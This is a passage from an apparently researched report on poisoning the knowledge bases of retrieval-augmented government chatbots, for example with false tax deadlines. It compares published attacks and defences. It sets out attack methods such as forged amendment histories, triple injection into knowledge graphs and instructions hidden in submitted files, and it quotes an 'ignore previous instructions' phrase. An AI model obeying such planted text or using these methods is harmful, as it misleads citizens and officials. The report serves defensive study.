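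The figure for MS MARCO is more informative because a random choice would have retrieved a planted document only about 5 per cent of the time. The measured rate was 66 per cent, and the models gave the false answer to 61 to 63 per cent of the questions. The models therefore seem to have adopted the false claim nearly every time they received it, so retrieval was probably the main obstacle to the attack on this dataset.

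### Comparing the success rates

The table shows the black-box results of all five attacks. CorruptRAG used the same three question collections as PoisonedRAG and probably searched the same passages.

| Attack | Planted texts per question | Genuine passages searched | Models | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, 2024 | 5 | 2.7 to 8.8 million | 8 | 88–99 |
| HijackRAG, 2024 | 5 | Not stated | 3 | 90–97 |
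| CorruptRAG, 2025 | 1 | Probably 2.7 to 8.8 million | 4 | 84–98 |
| AuthChain, 2025 | 1 | 2.7 to 8.8 million | 6 | 74–90 |
| ToxicRAG, 2026 | 1 | 115 to 9,139 | 4 | 61–91 |

The figures in the last column don't give a reliable ranking of the attacks, because each team chose its own models and its own test of success. The same attack can score very differently from one team to another. Three of the teams tested PoisonedRAG with a single planted text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues reported success rates of 52 to 83 per cent, Chang and colleagues 25 to 69 per cent, and Lu and colleagues 22 to 46 per cent.

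Differences between the models explain only part of this. Two of the teams tested it on MS MARCO with GPT-4o, the same retriever and five passages, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured 61 per cent and Chang and colleagues 25 per cent. They may have used different questions and false answers, and a model is more likely to repeat some false answers than others.

ToxicRAG's results vary too. In the main test, Llama 3 gave the false answer to 88 per cent of questions from the Natural Questions dataset. In a later comparison of retrievers, with what appear to be the same settings, it did so for 71 per cent. ToxicRAG never led the best rival attack by more than 11 percentage points, so a 17-point gap between two runs makes it doubtful that ToxicRAG is better. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that each figure comes from one run and claim no statistical significance.

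Across the studies, one well-written document can often change an answer, even when genuine passages contradict that document. The results are much less reliable for estimating how often this would happen at a particular tax office.

### Who can write to an official knowledge base

All five teams attacked research systems, not live government chatbots. Lu and colleagues say they put no planted document into a public search engine or a working knowledge base. The overnight change in America.gov's answers is not known to be a case of poisoning either. The success rates measure what happens once a false document is in the knowledge base, and all five teams assume that the attacker has already put it there.

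Editors and suppliers have the most direct access, and they can do more than the attackers in these studies, who could only add documents. An editor can also alter or delete genuine ones. In the worked example, an editor could change the date on both pages that give 31 January, which would leave two false dates and no right one. The retriever already ranks those pages highest, so the editor would not have to do anything more to get them retrieved.

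An outsider with a stolen password can make the same changes as the account's owner. The damage depends on how much of the knowledge base the account can change and how many chatbots use it. In Shanghai, a false file in the shared knowledge bases could reach officials in many departments.

When a chatbot automatically copies pages from other websites, people its operator doesn't know can add text to its knowledge base. For example, anyone who can edit one of the many sites behind America.gov can put text where its retriever may find it. A plain similarity score ignores which agency is responsible for a subject, so unless the operator adds a rule, a page about tax deadlines on a neglected site could outrank the tax authority's own page.

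Official websites also publish text written by people outside the agency, such as comments and responses to consultations. If the program copies these along with the agency's guidance, a member of the public can add text to the knowledge base without breaking into anything. A program that copies pages once a week may also store a false page that was online for only an hour, and the chatbot could go on using it until the next copy, even after the website's owner has corrected it.

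User feedback is dangerous only if the software stores it as knowledge, for example by saving corrections automatically. ChatGovt's dialogue summaries could pose a similar risk.

A false document uploaded by one user can affect the answers everyone else receives if the software adds it to a common index, but not if the software keeps it within that user's conversation. Assistants used by officials carry a different risk, because they may read files that the public has submitted. An applicant could hide an instruction in a supporting document, for example to recommend approval, and an official who asked for a summary would have no reason to expect it.

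### Closed collections and the open web

An outsider needs an accomplice, a stolen account or a gap in the copying process to plant a document in a closed knowledge base, which contains only material the operator has approved. If the chatbot searches the open web instead, the attacker only has to publish a page, because the chatbot may use any page its search engine finds.

Zou and colleagues list several ways to plant false documents, including fake news stories, malicious websites and edits to Wikipedia. They cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could tamper with 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's documents, far more than the few short texts their attack requires. They add that an insider could do the same to a company's private knowledge base.

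An attacker on the open web faces more competition, because a search engine may find many pages that correctly answer a popular question. But if the question is obscure, such as the appeal deadline for a minor local tax, his page could easily be among the few that seem to answer it.

Few people can add documents to a closed knowledge base, but it may contain little that contradicts a false one, because a well-run agency tries to state each rule in one place. ToxicRAG's success rates fit this pattern. They were highest on Natural Questions, at 86 to 91 per cent, where the index held little more than one genuine passage per question, and lowest on MS MARCO, where it held about 90 per question. The collections also differ in other ways, so the number of passages may not fully explain the difference in success rates.

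Many real systems fall between the two. America.gov reads only government websites, while ChatGovt also searches the wider web. In a system like ChatGovt, carefully controlling the official documents protects only the answers that come from them, and users may not know which parts of a reply came from elsewhere.

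## Tampering with structured facts and knowledge graphs

A false document usually has to compete with genuine ones, but a knowledge graph may hold only one fact on a subject. Anyone who can alter that fact, or add another beside it, can change the chatbot's answer. The access an attacker needs depends on how facts enter the graph. Staff may type in each triple of subject, relation and object, or a language model may extract the triples from documents.

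### A false date and a false link

Suppose the imaginary tax office stores these four triples.

| No. | Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Self-employed return | is due on | 31 January |
| 2 | Self-employed return | if late, incurs | Fixed penalty |
| 3 | Fixed penalty | appeals go to | Northgate office |
| 4 | Daily penalty | appeals go to | Southgate office |

A user asks, "When is my self-employed return due?" The program links the question to the entity "self-employed return" and the relation "is due on", and returns 31 January.

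An attacker now adds a triple that gives the due date as 31 March, so the program finds two dates. It may show both, take the first it finds, or prefer the newer entry, which is the false one, depending on how the developers wrote it. If a language model writes the answer, it has to choose between two dates with nothing to show which is right.

Another user asks where to appeal against the penalty for a late self-employed return. The program goes from the return to the fixed penalty, and from there to the Northgate office. This time the attacker adds a link from the return to the daily penalty. The program can now reach Southgate as well, and may send the user to an office that cannot hear the appeal. An employee who looks up Southgate will find nothing wrong, because triple 4 is true and the mistake is in the added link between the return and the daily penalty.

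An attacker who can edit triples could change the office in triple 3. This would misdirect everyone who asked about appealing a fixed penalty, whichever return they had filed late.

### Early attacks on graph reasoning

*On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Xi, Du and colleagues, 2023) studied such attacks on systems for security analysts and doctors. These systems give every entity an embedding, turn the question into another embedding and return the entities whose embeddings are closest to it. This lets them answer even when a fact is missing from the graph. But a false fact shifts the embeddings of the entities around it, so it can affect an answer even if it isn't one of the facts linking the question to that answer.

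The attacker could add false facts to the public sources that fed the graph. He could also plant misleading evidence that the user would include in the question, for example by making a piece of malware show an extra symptom. He had a copy of 50 or 70 per cent of the graph, but not the trained system. The table shows how often the attacker's chosen answer appeared among the system's top five.

| Subject of the question | No attack (%) | False facts (%) | Misleading evidence (%) | Both (%) |
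|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerabilities | 5 | 55 | 63 | 71 |
| Medical diagnosis | 2 | 37 | 42 | 52 |
| Medical treatment | 10 | 86 | 94 | 97 |
| General facts | 0 | 62 | 73 | 88 |

The chosen answer did not have to make sense. For general facts, the chosen answer to questions involving the degree of Doctor of Medicine was *The Communist Manifesto*. Performance on other questions fell by no more than five percentage points.

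A public chatbot usually gives one answer, not five, so these figures probably overstate the danger to its users. A program that looks up exact triples also has no embeddings for a false fact to shift. The attacks were less effective on questions with more conditions, because one false fact had to outweigh more true ones.

### Adding triples that a language model reads

In *RAG Safety*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested newer systems, in which a language model writes the answer from retrieved triples. Their attacker could read and add to the graph but not change or delete anything, because public graphs such as Wikidata often require extra permission for that. The attacker could use only entities and relations already in the graph, which made the additions harder to spot, and did not know the right answers or see the system's replies.

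For each question, GPT-4 proposed five plausible wrong answers. A second model, trained on the graph, predicted which relations a system would follow to reach an answer. The attacker then added up to 20 triples per question so that the same relations led to the wrong answers. These triples went into a part of the graph that held about 4,200 on average.

One question asked which language people speak in the place that appointed Michelle Bachelet to a government position. Before the attack, the graph linked Bachelet to Chile and Chile to Spanish. The attacker gave her German nationality, which led to the German language, and also linked Chile to Italian, French and other languages. A system called RoG then answered with Italian, German, French and Spanish. As with Southgate in the tax example, German got into the answer through a false first link followed by a true fact.

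The team tested four systems on WebQSP, a set of 1,628 questions that take one or two steps to answer. An answer counted as exactly right only if it contained every correct item and nothing else.

| System | Exactly right before (%) | Exactly right after (%) | Attacker's answer ranked first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 45.8 | 8.9 | 42.8 |
| SubgraphRAG | 51.3 | 27.5 | 18.9 |
| GCR | 44.3 | 34.5 | 14.4 |
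| G-retriever | 31.9 | 25.9 | 15.0 |

On a harder set of questions, which the team did not run on G-retriever, the attacker's answer came first 19 to 43 per cent of the time. Random false triples did much less damage, lowering RoG's exact score on WebQSP only to 40.9 per cent.

RoG's collapse was less severe than it looks, because about half the questions had several correct answers and one false item was enough to spoil a list. RoG still gave at least one correct answer to 75.6 per cent of questions, down from 85.9 per cent, so many users would have seen true and false answers side by side. The attacker predicted the relations with the same model that RoG uses, which may partly explain why RoG did worst.

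Zhao and colleagues identify retrieval as the weak stage. The retrievers picked up at least one false triple for more than 90 per cent of the questions because they had no mechanism for separating false triples from true ones. The language models were more selective. On the harder questions, SubgraphRAG repeated a false answer in only about half the cases where it had retrieved one. When a model did repeat false answers, they usually made up most of its reply.

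The test made retrieval fairly easy for the attacker, because each search covered only a prepared part of the graph around the subject of the question, and that part contained the false triples. Real systems often start their search from the same subject, though, so a false triple attached to it would still have a good chance of being retrieved.

The model trained on the graph gave the best answers before the attack, but its F1 score fell the furthest, from 70.3 to 38.1. The score for GPT-4, which wrote its answers from the same triples, fell from 61.3 to 37.3. An agency that trains a model to rely on its graph may therefore lose most of the benefit if someone tampers with the graph.

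### False histories in graphs built from documents

Many systems build their graph automatically, in a design called GraphRAG. A language model reads the documents, extracts entities and relations, and joins them into one graph. In the original version, the program then groups closely linked entities and writes a summary of each group. The attacker has to plant text whose content survives this process.

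*KEPo* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) explains why ordinary poisoned text often fails against chatbots that retrieve from a knowledge graph. A planted order such as "ignore previous instructions" contains no entities or relations, so nothing from it enters the graph. PoisonedRAG's texts open with the target question, which states no fact. The false statement that follows does enter the graph, but it often forms a small cluster with few links to anything else, and the retriever ranks such clusters low.

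KEPo overcomes this with a forged account of how a fact changed. The attacker first asks the system the target question and notes the genuine answer. A language model then invents a later event that leads to the false answer, a plausible path from the genuine fact to that event, and an earlier state of affairs that led to the genuine fact. It also invents sources. For the tax office, the text might say that the deadline moved to 31 January some years ago and has now moved to 31 March. Because the text mentions the genuine deadline, the program links the false one to the existing entry, and the dates make the false deadline look like the current rule.

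The researchers explain the effect with conditional perplexity, which measures how surprising a text Y is to a language model that has already read X:

C-PPL(Y | X) = p(Y | X)^(−1/|Y|)

Here p is the probability of Y given X, and |Y| is its length in tokens. A false claim of ten tokens with a probability of one in a million given the stored facts would have a perplexity of 4.0. If it followed a ten-token history that had a probability of one in 10,000 and made the claim almost certain, the perplexity of the whole text would be only 1.6.

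The argument is weaker than it looks, because even a history as improbable as the claim would lower the figure to 2.0 when the formula spread the same improbability over twice as many tokens. The team also assumes that the history is more probable than the bare claim. The test results are better evidence. The table gives average success rates on three question collections, including rates for CorruptRAG, which labels the right answer outdated but gives no history.

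| System | PoisonedRAG (%) | CorruptRAG (%) | KEPo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG, searching group summaries | 10.7 | 18.7 | 31.7 |
| GraphRAG, searching entities and relations | 40.1 | 54.1 | 72.2 |
| LightRAG, searching broad themes | 27.2 | 42.3 | 50.3 |
| LightRAG, searching entities and relations | 33.1 | 57.8 | 65.3 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6 | 52.4 | 61.7 |
| Plain RAG | 79.8 | 79.9 | 79.8 |

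The false history raised the success rate by roughly 8 to 18 points over CorruptRAG on every graph system, but made no difference on plain RAG. Linking several false histories added only another point or two. KEPo still succeeded less often on every graph system than on plain RAG, especially when the graph system searched group summaries, where a short planted text has little influence.

Yingyan He's master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (2026), reports a similar result from a direct comparison of two attacks on a LightRAG system built on British building regulations. Each attack planted five passages for each of 150 questions. A text attack modelled on PoisonedRAG succeeded on 33 questions, and an attack aimed at the graph succeeded on 22. An attack counted as successful only if the answer contained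 the attacker's value and none of the correct ones.

The graph attack included no claim that a rule had changed, so its result may understate the effect of a false amendment history. In a small separate test, invented amendment notices appeared in all 18 answers, often next to the correct value.

### What the checks caught

The usual protection for a graph is a schema, a set of rules about which relations it allows, what kinds of entity they may connect and how many values each may have. A rule that every return has exactly one due date would catch the false date of 31 March, but the schema would miss the false link to the daily penalty, because a late return may incur more than one penalty and the daily penalty is the right kind of entity.

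Checking entity types offers little protection against the published attacks. Xi and colleagues allowed only false facts whose relation already connected entities of the same types. The attacker in the 2025 study used existing entities and relations, and asked for wrong answers that sounded plausible. Neither team tested a limit on the number of values.

Xi and colleagues tested a filter that removes the facts that fit worst with their neighbours. When they raised the share of facts removed from 10 to 30 per cent, the success rate of the false-fact attack on vulnerability questions fell by 23 percentage points. But the system's score on other vulnerability questions also fell, from 93 to 72 per cent. The attacker had chosen the false facts using the same measure of fit, so the filter removed many true facts along with them. The team also trained the system on questions with misleading evidence.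 This helped when the attacker wanted one particular answer, but much less when any wrong answer would do, and it could not help against attacks that used only false facts.

Three common defences against planted instructions barely affected KEPo. Chen and colleagues reworded the questions, told the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text, and scanned that text for suspicious commands. KEPo's success rate on one collection fell from 41.6 per cent to between 41.0 and 41.5 per cent. This is unsurprising because a forged history contains no commands and does not depend on the exact wording of the question.

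A more direct check compares stored values with a separate table of correct ones. Yingyan He compiled 145 such values from the building regulations and had the program remove any relation that contradicted them, but the table covered only 74 of the 150 questions. The experiments also included a filter to remove passages from unapproved files and a check that compared each sentence in the answer with the evidence it cited.

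Six of the seven combinations of these defences met the target of cutting the attack's success rate to 10 per cent or to half its undefended level, whichever was lower. The table of values on its own was probably the one that failed, as every other combination included the filter or the sentence check. The combinations with the sentence check succeeded mainly by refusing to answer 69 to 80 per cent of the poisoned questions, and they lowered accuracy by up to 74 percentage points when there was no attack. The file filter caused no measurable loss of accuracy in one configuration, but a variant lowered it by 32 points.

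The filter held back passages from unapproved files, but not the descriptions of entities and relations that the program had already extracted from those files. In a later test, a genuine amendment was missing from the approved list, yet its wording still reached the model through those descriptions for 14 of 16 questions. The descriptions did not record which document they came from, so the filter could not have traced them. An operator therefore has to check files before the program builds the graph from them.

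Labels that show how credible each source is may help, but they do not stop every attack. Yingyan He cites a test in which such labels cut the success rate of another graph attack from 89.2 to 45.7 per cent. The retriever still returned the labelled falsehoods, and the model still treated many of them as true.

### When structured storage is safer

A small graph that staff maintain by hand is probably safer than a large collection of documents. An outsider cannot add to the graph by publishing a web page, and each fact is short enough to check against the law. A tax office with 300 rates and deadlines could have a second employee approve every change.

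A false fact that gets past the editors is more dangerous as a bare triple than as a passage of text, because it is harder to spot. A false passage may have an odd style, an old date or neighbouring text that contradicts it, but a bare triple has none of these clues, and the chatbot may put it into the same ready-made sentence as a true one. Small editing teams can increase the danger if the employee who enters a fact is the only person who checks it.

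A graph built automatically from documents lacks most of the advantages of a small one. KEPo's results suggest that such a graph makes poisoning harder, but anyone who can plant a document can still try to use it to add a false fact to the graph, which may not show where the fact came from.

For deadlines and rates, the safer design is a short list of triples that staff maintain separately from any automatically generated graph. Each triple should record its legal source and the dates when it applies, and a second person should approve it. If two values conflict, the program should follow the legal source rather than default to the newer entry, because an attacker can easily give a false fact a later date.

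## Keeping false documents out of the answer

An operator can check a document at several points between its arrival and the chatbot's answer. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 135 works that appeared up to April 2026 and sorts the defences into four layers.

| Layer | What the operator controls | Studies of defences |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Which documents enter the knowledge base, and how staff trace and remove bad ones | 4 |
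| Retrieval | Which candidate passages go on to the language model | 12 |
| Influence | What a passage can do to the answer once the model has it | 21 |
| Access rights | Who can retrieve a document or learn what it contains | 19 |

In 42 of the 64 studies of attacks, the attacker starts by planting material before retrieval, but only four studies examine defences that act at that stage. Most researchers instead assume the false document is already in the knowledge base and try to limit the damage.

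### Before a document enters the knowledge base

The simplest source control is a list of approved publishers. The program that loads documents accepts only files from those publishers. A digital signature makes the list harder to bypass. The publisher's software calculates a signature from the document and a secret key, and the loading program checks it with a matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed even one character after signing.

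A signature shows who approved a text but doesn't prove that the text is true. An intruder with an editor's password may be able to get a false deadline signed like any other page, so a second employee should approve each change from a separate account. A version history makes this review practical because it stores every earlier text with the date of the change and the name of the person who made it. A reviewer at the imaginary tax office could see, without rereading the whole guide, that "31 January" had become "31 March", and should then check the new date against the law. However, urgent corrections also have to wait for approval.

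After an incident, staff have to delete the false file and any of its passages, their embeddings, and summaries or triples generated from it that remain in the knowledge base, then restore the last good version. If the chatbot records which passages it used for each answer, staff can also find out how many people received answers based on the false file.

An operator can also add more texts containing the correct answer, so that false ones are less likely to outnumber them. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 attacks on ordinary question collections and on versions expanded in this way. With the added texts, the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG fell from 62 to 11 per cent on Natural Questions and from 81 to 20 per cent on HotpotQA. One version of CorruptRAG, which presents the right answer as outdated,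 still succeeded on about half the questions in both collections.

A tax office could therefore state its deadline on several approved pages. But staff would have to update every page when the deadline changed, and any page they missed would become a false document.

### Filtering what the retriever finds

Early filters looked for odd text. One common test measures perplexity, or how hard a text is for a language model to predict. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) describes perplexity checks and paraphrasing as ineffective against PoisonedRAG, an attack that uses a language model to write false statements that read smoothly. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports that a perplexity filter also had limited success on technical collections. Such filters may work poorly on tax guidance too, since its genuine passages are full of unusual terms.

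Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use a different signal. A planted text has to resemble the question and also push a particular answer, so it tends to pack the words of both into a small space. Honest passages usually cover more ground. The team's filter, FilterRAG, works between the retriever and the main language model. For each retrieved passage, a smaller language model answers the question from that passage alone. The program then calculates:

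Freq-Density(d) = Σ count(w, d) / U(d)

Here d is the passage, U(d) is the number of different words in it, and count(w, d) is how often the word w occurs in it. The sum runs over the words in the passage that are close in meaning to a word in the question or in the small model's answer. The filter removes every passage whose score reaches a threshold, which the team normally set at 0.2.

Suppose a planted passage about the filing deadline has 30 different words, and words from the question and answer occur 12 times. Its density is 12 / 30 = 0.40, so the filter removes it. A section of the genuine guide has 150 different words and 15 such occurrences, so its density is 0.10 and the filter keeps it.

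The team tested the filter against PoisonedRAG with 100 questions from each of three collections. They had the retriever return two planted and two genuine passages, at most two of which went on to the main model. The table gives the results for GPT-4.

| Collection | Correct, no attack (%) | Correct, attack without filter (%) | Correct, attack with FilterRAG (%) | False answer, attack with FilterRAG (%) |
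|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 90.8 | 0.0 | 87.0 | 9.0 |
| MS MARCO | 85.1 | 17.3 | 84.0 | 9.0 |
| Natural Questions | 83.3 | 11.9 | 81.8 | 3.0 |

Without the filter, GPT-4 gave the false answer to 82 to 90 per cent of the questions. With the filter, the rates were close to the 2 to 9 per cent the team measured with no attack.

These are good results, but the test was easy for the filter because the list always included two genuine passages. A real attacker might fill the whole list with false ones. The outcome also depends heavily on the threshold, as the results for MS MARCO show.

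| Threshold | Planted share of passages passed on (%) | False answers (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 62.4 |
| 0.2 | 6.5 | 9 | 84.0 |
| 0.3 | 23.0 | 20 | 76.4 |
| 0.4 | 54.0 | 32 | 46.2 |

At 0.1 the filter caught nearly every planted text but also removed many genuine ones. Even at 0.2, accuracy on HotpotQA with the Llama 3 model was 53.6 per cent, against 66.5 per cent with no attack. The paper's conclusion gives the gap as no more than 0.2 per cent, which is true only of its best results.

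Honest texts on a tax website may be especially easy to mistake for planted ones. Five of the nine different words in "The deadline for filing a return is 31 January" come from the question or the answer. Even if the program ignores words such as "the", the density is 0.56, well above that of the planted passage in the example. This filter could remove the best entries from a knowledge base made of short, direct answers.

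The team also built ML-FilterRAG, which combines the density with perplexity and two other measures and learns from examples which texts to reject. It was usually a little more accurate. However, its training examples imitated the planted texts of the attack that the team then used to test it, so the results provide little evidence about how it would perform against other attacks, which the team did not try.

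The team also did not test an attacker who knew how the filter worked, but one of their experiments suggests what such an attacker could do. When the filter counted only exact matches between words, 41.5 per cent of the passages it let through were planted. An attacker could exploit that version with synonyms, which is why the normal version compares meanings. Padding a false claim with unrelated sentences might still get it past the normal version. The filter also has to run the small model once for every candidate passage, and the team left a full study of this extra computation for later.

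### Tracing the words that drive the answer

A method called TRACE looks for the same influential words in several passages. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, measure how strongly each token in a passage affects what the model is about to write:

Influence(x_i) = ‖∇ log P(y | x_1 … x_n)‖

In this formula, x_i is the embedding of the i-th token, and y is a fixed opening, "Yes, the answer is:". P is the probability that the model writes this opening after reading the text. The symbol ∇ stands for how fast the logarithm of that probability changes as x_i changes, and the bars turn the result into a single number. A token has high influence if a tiny change to its embedding would make the opening much more or less likely.

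The program takes the five most influential tokens in each passage, leaving out punctuation, very common words and words from the question. It joins neighbouring tokens into phrases and keeps those that recur in several passages. If four of five passages give a false deadline of "31 March", that date should be among the phrases kept. The program then repeats the calculation with each of these phrases in place of the fixed opening, and raises an alarm if the same influential tokens still recur across passages. The whole check runs before the chatbot answers.

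The team tested TRACE on PoisonedRAG with five planted texts per question, five retrieved passages and six small open models. At its most sensitive setting, TRACE detected more than 90 per cent of the attacks in nearly every test. At a more balanced setting, it averaged 88 per cent detection on three of the models, with false alarms on 13 per cent of harmless questions. A stricter setting cut false alarms to 7.7 per cent. TRACE can also reveal what the attacker wanted the chatbot to say. At the sensitive setting, its list of suspicious tokens included part of the false answer in about 90 per cent of cases on two collections and over 70 per cent on HotpotQA.

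An older method, RAGForensics, uses a language model to trace a wrong answer back to the passages responsible, so someone must first suspect that the answer is wrong. In the team's comparison, it detected 85 to 99 per cent of the attacks and took 5 to 17 seconds per question. TRACE detected 95 to 100 per cent and took about one second with two of the models, but nine with the third. Even a one-second delay before every answer is noticeable.

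The false alarms are a bigger problem because attacks are rare. Suppose a chatbot answers 100,000 questions and 100 of them retrieve planted texts. With the balanced setting, TRACE would detect about 88 of these attacks but also raise some 13,100 false alarms, so only one alarm in 150 would be real. Chen and colleagues give the same warning in general terms and recommend using TRACE as a first screening step rather than to block answers automatically.

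Agreement among genuine passages can also trigger TRACE. The team found 17 questions for which at least three genuine passages supported the right answer, and TRACE raised a false alarm in 39 per cent of the tests on them. A tax office that repeated its deadline on several pages to outnumber false documents would therefore probably get more false alarms. TRACE also needs access to the model's internals to calculate influence, so an agency can't use it with a model it reaches only through a supplier's service.

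TRACE is not designed to detect a single planted document, because nothing recurs. Dahal and Xiong (2026) found in *Prevented is Not Protected* that detectors based on similarity scores, by contrast, do worse against several planted passages than against one. One such detector looks for an unusual gap between the scores of the retrieved passages. On HotpotQA with one planted passage, it stopped 59 of the 60 answers that contained the false claim. With five planted passages, it stopped none of 96, probably because all five scored about equally high and left no gap. On Natural Questions, it stopped half of these answers with one planted passage and 1 of 92 with five.

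### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a system that limits how much any one passage can affect the answer, whereas filters try to identify the false passage. The language model answers the question from each passage alone, and RobustRAG then combines the answers. An attacker can no longer plant a passage that instructs the model to ignore the others, because the model never sees them together.

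The simplest way to combine the answers is a vote. In the tax office's example, two of the five passages give 31 January, and the model answers "I don't know" when given each of the other three. Each planted passage replaces the lowest-ranked passage.

| Planted passages | Votes for 31 January | Votes for 31 March | "I don't know" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | Right date |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Right date |
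| 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | False date |

The team can prove in advance when a vote is safe. Let k′ be the number of planted passages, and count only the votes from the k − k′ honest passages that remain. If v₁ is the number of votes for the leading answer and v₂ the number for the runner-up, no planted text can change the result when:

v₁ − v₂ > k′

With one planted passage, the difference is 2 − 0 = 2, which is more than 1, so the right date wins whatever the attacker writes. With three, the difference would have to be more than 3 to guarantee this, but it is still 2. Even if all five genuine passages had contained the right date, three planted passages would have replaced three of them and won by three votes to two.

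The vote is also weak if only one honest passage holds the answer, as may be the case for many official rules. A single planted passage then ties the vote at one each. The program could require at least two votes, but then it would reject the right answer even when nobody was attacking.

Answering from each passage separately can also fail when the answer is spread over several passages. For example, one page may give a deadline and another an exception for people who have just started a business. The model never processes the two together, so it may not apply the exception to a user who qualifies. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer, and they suggest breaking harder questions into parts.

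A plain vote works for multiple-choice questions but isn't enough for free text, where "31 January" and "the end of January" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts the keywords from each separate answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and keeps those whose count reaches min(0.2 × n, 3), where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages. These settings suit the ten passages that the team normally used. An operator who copied them for five passages would get little protection, because the required count would never be more than one, and a false date such as "31 March" would be kept even if only one answer contained it.

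The team tested the defence on two small models with ten passages, one of which the attacker controlled. It guaranteed a correct answer to 69 to 71 per cent of multiple-choice questions, whatever the attacker wrote, but to only 26 to 38 per cent of questions with short written answers. Actual attacks succeeded no more than 15 per cent of the time with the defence, compared with up to 97 per cent on short answers without it. When there was no attack, accuracy stayed about the same in most of these tests and fell by seven percentage points in the worst case. Answers took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long. The guarantee disappeared if the attacker controlled five of the ten passages.

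A more recent paper, *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026), proposes limiting the connections the model can draw between the passages it reads. This needs no extra training, components or filter.

### How the defences did in later tests

Dahal and Xiong tested an adapted version of RobustRAG's keyword method with five passages, as in the tax office example. They also tested an adapted version of TrustRAG, which filters out suspicious passages and then has the model settle conflicts between the rest and what it learned in training. They attacked a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters using PoisonedRAG texts. Another language model judged whether each answer endorsed the false claim. The table covers the 77 to 79 questions in each test on which the judging model reached a clear verdict for both defences.

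| Test | False claim endorsed, keyword method (%) | False claim endorsed, TrustRAG (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, one planted passage | 38 | 11 |
| HotpotQA, five planted passages | 71 | 10 |
| Natural Questions, one planted passage | 23 | 9 |
| Natural Questions, five planted passages | 57 | 3 |

Without a defence, one planted passage led the model to endorse the false claim for 35 per cent of all HotpotQA questions and 42 per cent of those from Natural Questions. The keyword method therefore helped little or not at all on HotpotQA. With five planted passages it failed on most questions, as one would expect from the way it counts votes. The original thresholds, if the team kept them, may also partly explain why it did poorly with one planted passage.

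TrustRAG did much better, and *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also found it the most effective of three defences. With five planted passages, there may be no honest passage left to use, so its success there probably comes from the model's training. If a tax office had just changed a rule, TrustRAG might therefore discard the honest new page because it contradicted what the model had learned. The question collections date from 2018 and 2019, so the test does not show how often this would happen.

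TrustRAG's effect on ordinary answers is also unclear. When there was no attack, the judging model failed to classify 147 of 200 TrustRAG answers on HotpotQA as correct or incorrect, compared with 80 of 200 without a defence. The answers may have become vaguer, which would make them less useful to a taxpayer who needs a specific date.

Telling the model to be careful with unreliable evidence, the simplest defence tested, raised the share of false claims it endorsed from 35 to 61 per cent on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 per cent on Natural Questions.

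The usual way to count successful attacks is to look for the false answer anywhere in the reply. By this measure, TrustRAG seemed useless in the study's test on HotpotQA with one planted passage, because it removed the false answer from 20 replies and added it to 20 others. The researchers read all 40 pairs of replies and confirmed 16 of the removals but only 6 of the additions. In the other 14 additions, the chatbot had mentioned the false answer to question or reject it. An operator who relied on the automatic count would therefore have rejected a defence that worked.

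Attackers also adapt. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) describes an attack called Confundo, in which a language model learns to write planted texts that still work after the chatbot's software has split, re-ranked and paraphrased them. *DenialRAG* (2026) tests several defences against an attack that plants a single document. One defence, AstuteRAG, which also compares passages with the model's own knowledge, did well with some models, but with Mistral-7B the attack still succeeded on 75 to 86 per cent of questions. Another, RobustRAG, sharply reduced success rates in many tests, but not all.

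Few teams have tested their own defence against an attacker who knows how it works. Xu and colleagues name RobustRAG and one other as notable exceptions, so the published success rates of other defences may be too optimistic. In the benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, detection methods barely affected most attacks. Defences that combined several methods worked best, but they only partly stopped the attacks.

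### Access rights

The survey's last layer mainly protects confidential information. The program checks which documents a user may see and searches only those. In a knowledge graph, it has to repeat the check each time it follows a relation, because a permitted fact may lead to a forbidden one. Xu and colleagues note that privacy controls often make a system slower or its answers less useful.

Access rights can also keep a false document uploaded by one user out of other users' answers. They don't block a false page that everyone is allowed to read, and pages on a tax website are usually open to everyone.

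### When the authors are known

The defences in these tests have to judge a passage by its wording, its score or its agreement with other passages. An official knowledge base can also record who wrote and approved each document. That record is better evidence because a program can check it without judging the text, and a forger cannot change it by writing more skilfully.

The record can also settle a tied vote. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) marks which retrieved passages contradict each other and keeps the largest set without a contradiction. In a tie, it keeps the set with higher-ranked passages. Suppose the tax office's retriever returns one correct passage with 31 January, one planted passage with 31 March and three with no date. Either dated passage is compatible with the three undated ones, so there are two sets of four. If the program ranks passages by similarity to the question, the planted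 one comes first and the program keeps the false date. Ranking them by publisher, with the tax authority's legal pages at the top, makes it keep the right date instead.

Ranking passages by source stops helping when the record of the source is wrong or too vague. An intruder who publishes through a stolen account gets the account owner's rank, and a planted page with the highest rank may do more damage than it would in a system that treated all passages alike. When a contractor loads thousands of files under one account, the record shows who loaded them but may not show who wrote them. The authors' identities are also lost when a program copies public comments from an official website and labels them with the agency's name.

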